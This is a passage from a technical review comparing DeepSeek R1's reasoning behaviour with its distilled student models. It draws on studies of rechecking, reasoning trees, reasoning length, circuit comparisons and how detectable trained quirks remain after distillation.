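Li and colleagues conclude that the distilled models largely preserve their teacher's profile. The students' shares of verifying are close to R1's, and the 32B student is closer to R1 than the smaller ones on both exploring and verifying. But QwQ-32B, which is not a distilled R1 model, has a similar share of verifying. Much of the resemblance may therefore be common to models that write long reasoning, rather than specific to distillation from R1.

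Counts of this kind also don't show whether the checking achieves anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a model reaches its first answer. They located every candidate answer in 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and compared each answer with the next. The models included R1-0528, its student R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and two students of the original R1 (the 7B Qwen and the 8B Llama).

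In all eight models, more than 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This is some of the best evidence that a finding about checking in the distilled models also holds for a full-size R1, although the version tested was R1-0528, not the January release. The evidence covers only behavior, and a model whose first answer is usually right has little to correct. A sharper comparison would count how many of its wrong first answers each model goes on to fix.

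### Reasoning as a tree with jumps

Shares of tokens don't show the order in which a model does things. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of that order by turning each solution into a tree of partial solutions, with a branch connecting each one to the partial solution it builds on. The model moves through the tree in jumps, each of which is a calculation, a verification or a backtrack. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the tree and the jumps from the text.

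The team then defined two scores for comparing a pair of solutions. Tree similarity measures whether they divide the problem up in the same way:

tree similarity = 1 − (nodes to insert or delete) / (nodes in the larger tree)

If the student's tree matches the teacher's five-node tree except for one missing node, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The score does not depend on what the nodes contain.

Jump similarity compares how the two models move. For each solution, the team calculated how often each kind of jump follows each other kind, which gives a 3 × 3 table of probabilities. With P and Q as the two tables and M as their average, the score is

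jump similarity = 1 − [½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)]

where KL is the same measure of distance between predictions that Venhoff and colleagues used to choose their layers. Suppose that after a calculation the teacher calculates again 70% of the time, verifies 20% and backtracks 10%, while the student's figures are 80%, 10% and 10%. The student checks half as often, yet the score for this row is about 0.99. A high jump similarity can therefore hide a large difference in checking.

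The teacher in this study was the full R1, which the team ran through DeepSeek's online service. The table shows how similar two distilled models were to their base models and to R1 on MATH-500 and Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24.

| Distilled model and test | Tree similarity to base | Tree similarity to R1 | Jump similarity to base | Jump similarity to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
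| Qwen 14B, MATH-500 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 14B, Game of 24 | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| Qwen 32B, MATH-500 | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 32B, Game of 24 | 0.294 | 0.435 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

The distilled models' jumps were closer to R1's than to their base models' in every case, but their trees were clearly closer to R1's only on Game of 24. On MATH-500, the 14B model's tree was about equally close to R1's and its base model's, while the 32B model's tree was closer to its base model's. So on ordinary mathematics problems, distillation seems to have had more effect on when the models check and backtrack than on how they break a problem down.

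The small differences are weak evidence, because human reviewers accepted only 81% of Gemini's extractions from R1's MATH-500 solutions at the first attempt. The results also depend on the extractor. On test cases with known trees and jumps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's jumps scored 0.67 for similarity to the correct ones, against 0.94 for Gemini's. Zeng and colleagues also point out that identical trees can contain different mathematics, and that two models can get a perfect jump similarity score even if one leaves all its checking to the end and the other checks as it goes.

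The team also found that the distilled models explored and verified more than their base models, as R1 does, but that a smaller share of the solutions they tried were correct. They still solved more Game of 24 puzzles than the base models because they tried more solutions.

Zeng and colleagues made a looser comparison between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. QwQ explored and verified more, and more often continued after finding a correct solution, but the distilled model had a higher share of correct attempts on MATH-500. They treat this as a preliminary comparison of SFT and RL, and warn that the two models' training data and training time may differ greatly. QwQ is also an imperfect example of RL because its training seems to have included SFT.

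### Which problems get more reasoning

Two models can match on average and still reason at length on different problems. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with R1, all six original distilled models and six chat models from the same families. The tasks were mostly short problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgment. For each task, the paper examined whether the problems that led to unusually long reasoning in R1 also did so in the other models.

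The distilled models' overall reasoning length was close to R1's, but their lengths on individual problems had an average correlation of only 0.32 with R1's. The average was 0.39 for the chat models, which had never trained on R1's text, though the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.09). These results give no sign that distillation made the students more like R1 in which problems they reason about at greater length.

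Hu, Peng and colleagues also compared reasoning length with the time people took on the same problems. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the chat models and 0.34 for the distilled models. They conclude that RL teaches a model to match its effort to the problem, while imitation teaches it only to copy the length of the reasoning.

That conclusion is tentative for several reasons. R1 was fine-tuned on the same 800,000 samples as its students, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RL. Dev3, the checkpoint from just before R1's final RL stage, would be the right comparison. Different problems may also be hard for a small model, in which case different lengths would be sensible. Finally, DeepSeek started from a chat model only for the 70B Llama, so comparisons with chat models can't show that distillation made the other five students worse than they had been.

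The team generated one solution per problem, always taking the most likely next token. DeepSeek recommends sampling instead, and solution lengths can vary a good deal from run to run. It would help to know how well R1's lengths on one run predict its lengths on another. If that correlation were about 0.9, 0.32 would be a serious mismatch, but if it were 0.5, the students would be doing much better than they seem to be.

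The team also reports that distillation multiplies a model's tokens per correct answer by about 2.44, regardless of the problem. But they fitted that number to averages, which can't show that reasoning grew by the same factor on every problem.

### Why similar text can come from different mechanisms

Suppose R1 and a student both calculate that 17 × 24 = 408, write "Wait, let me check that", and get 408 again. Every count and tree built from the two texts would be the same, even if R1 wrote "Wait" because something in its activations marked the result as uncertain and the student wrote it because the word often followed calculations in its training data.

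A teacher and its student can produce different text even when they share the same mechanisms. The 1.5B student explores more than R1, for example, but it is also much weaker at mathematics. If both models explore whenever they get stuck, the student would explore more just because it gets stuck more often.

An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows that the text can be misleading about what a student has learned. They took solutions with many rechecks and made six versions, cut off after the first through sixth candidate answers. Then they fine-tuned two chat models, an 8B Llama and a 7B Qwen, on each version with the same number of training tokens. With solutions from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Results with solutions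 from R1 were similar.

Training on text full of rechecking mainly made the students better at getting the answer right the first time. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer solutions expose a model to more ways of solving the same problem. Someone who saw only the students' accuracy and frequent rechecking could easily conclude that they had learned to correct themselves.

Some internal patterns may pass from teacher to student. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compares which sentences of a solution certain attention heads attend to most in each model. The teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a student of R1, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both read the same 128 solutions. On one of two measures, their agreement on mathematics problems rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it, and on MMLU from 0.67 to 0.71. Most of the agreement existed before distillation, so it probably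 reflects the solutions themselves. The increase is evidence of inheritance, but it only concerns which sentences the models draw on, and they could still use those sentences differently.

Researchers could make a similar comparison with R1 using a measure that doesn't depend on a model's dimensions. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) grouped the activations from each reasoning step into clusters and traced the model's path between them. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B returned to earlier clusters about five times per solution, considerably more often than its base model. Researchers could count these returns in R1 to see whether they happen about as often.

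### Students that drop their teachers' components

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares teachers and students component by component. Its main pair is GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and its student DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters, 6 layers). The paper repeats the comparison on BERT and DistilBERT, and on Llama-3.1-8B and a 4B student called Minitron.

The main task was to continue a series of numbers hidden among other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." To find the circuit for this task, meaning the attention heads and MLPs that perform it, they disabled components in turn. They kept each one whose loss reduced performance by at least 20%. The measure of performance was the logit difference:

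logit difference = log(probability of the correct number / probability of the last number shown)

GPT-2's logit difference averaged 6.12, which makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the wrong one. DistilGPT2's averaged 3.75, or about 43 times as likely. Disabling everything outside the circuit reduced each model's logit difference by about a fifth. Disabling the circuit itself reduced it to slightly below zero in both models, so the circuits account for most of the models' ability to favor the correct number.

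To match components between models, Haskins and Adams compared the attention patterns of the heads and the main directions in which the MLPs' activations vary. They also developed an alignment score that gives more weight to the components with the most influence on the task. The student kept some functions, combined others in a single component, and dropped others. For example, DistilGPT2 has no equivalent of an early GPT-2 head that attends to earlier items of the same kind. The students also depended more heavily on fewer components. The other two pairs showed the same broad pattern, with differences in detail.

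R1 is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-2, and predicting the next number in a series involves no written reasoning or backtracking. The distillation method also differed. DistilGPT2 learned to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information about the teacher than the sampled text used to train R1's students. The students in this study are also smaller than their teachers, so any model of their size may need some of the same reorganization to do the task. Comparing them with models of the same size trained without a teacher would help separate the effects of size and distillation.

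These differences mostly weaken the case for substituting the distilled models for R1. If students trained on their teacher's full predictions still rearrange its computation, there is little reason to expect Qwen and Llama models trained only on R1's text to reproduce R1's computation. These models also started with components from their own pretraining and may never have had equivalents of R1's, so "dropping" components is not an accurate description of how they differ from R1.

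### Students built on a different base model

The closest parallel to R1 and its students is a set of models from July 2026 with only about a billion parameters each. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) trained 61 models from the OLMo and Gemma families, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. Researchers use such "model organisms" to test whether white-box methods can uncover a known behavior.

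The team then used these models as teachers for 96 students. Each student began as a clean model from the other family and was trained with SFT on text its teacher generated. The team adjusted the training so that each student showed the quirk about as often as its teacher.

The main test used an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain English. An investigator model, which wasn't told the quirk, had to identify it from the oracle's answers. The activations came from prompts unrelated to the quirk.

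| Models examined | Quirk identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1 |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3 |
| Students of teachers trained on example chats | 28.9 |
| Students of teachers trained on documents about the quirk | 21.7 |
| Students of teachers trained on pairs of better and worse replies | 5.6 |

The students were harder to interpret in every combination of quirk and model family, by 5 to 55 points. Three other methods, including steering, showed similar trends in a subset of students. So models that behaved alike could give very different results under the same white-box method. Chance in training is unlikely to explain this, because changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one quirk for which this was tested.

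Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves an obvious trace because its data is written in an unnatural style. A student learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary replies, so it doesn't pick up that trace. The experiments can't show whether the change of family also matters, because every student had a different base from its teacher. Training some students from their teacher's own base would answer this, but the team avoided it because a student that shares its teacher's base can pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to them.

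R1's students also learned by SFT on text from a teacher in another family, which makes this a better match than GPT-2 and DistilGPT2. But several differences remain:

- The teachers and students were about the same size, while R1 is nearly ten times as large as even its biggest student.
- A quirk appears only in certain contexts, while backtracking runs through almost everything R1 and its students write.
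- None of the teachers acquired its quirk through RL on its own scored attempts.
- R1's samples are in a very distinctive style, so they may have left a much more obvious trace in the distilled models than the quirky teachers' ordinary replies left in theirs.

The result matters most for negative findings. If a method detects no self-verification in a distilled model, it might still detect it in R1, because distillation can make a behavior harder to detect without making it rarer. Hu, Ward and colleagues traced a "Wait" in the distilled 7B Qwen and found no answer-checking feature behind it. The distillation result is one more reason not to assume the same of R1. Positive findings are no safer to apply to R1, since the distilled model may have learned the behavior differently.

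Findings about refusal in the distilled models are less likely to apply to R1 than findings about checking arithmetic, because only R1 is known to have had the safety training that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe.
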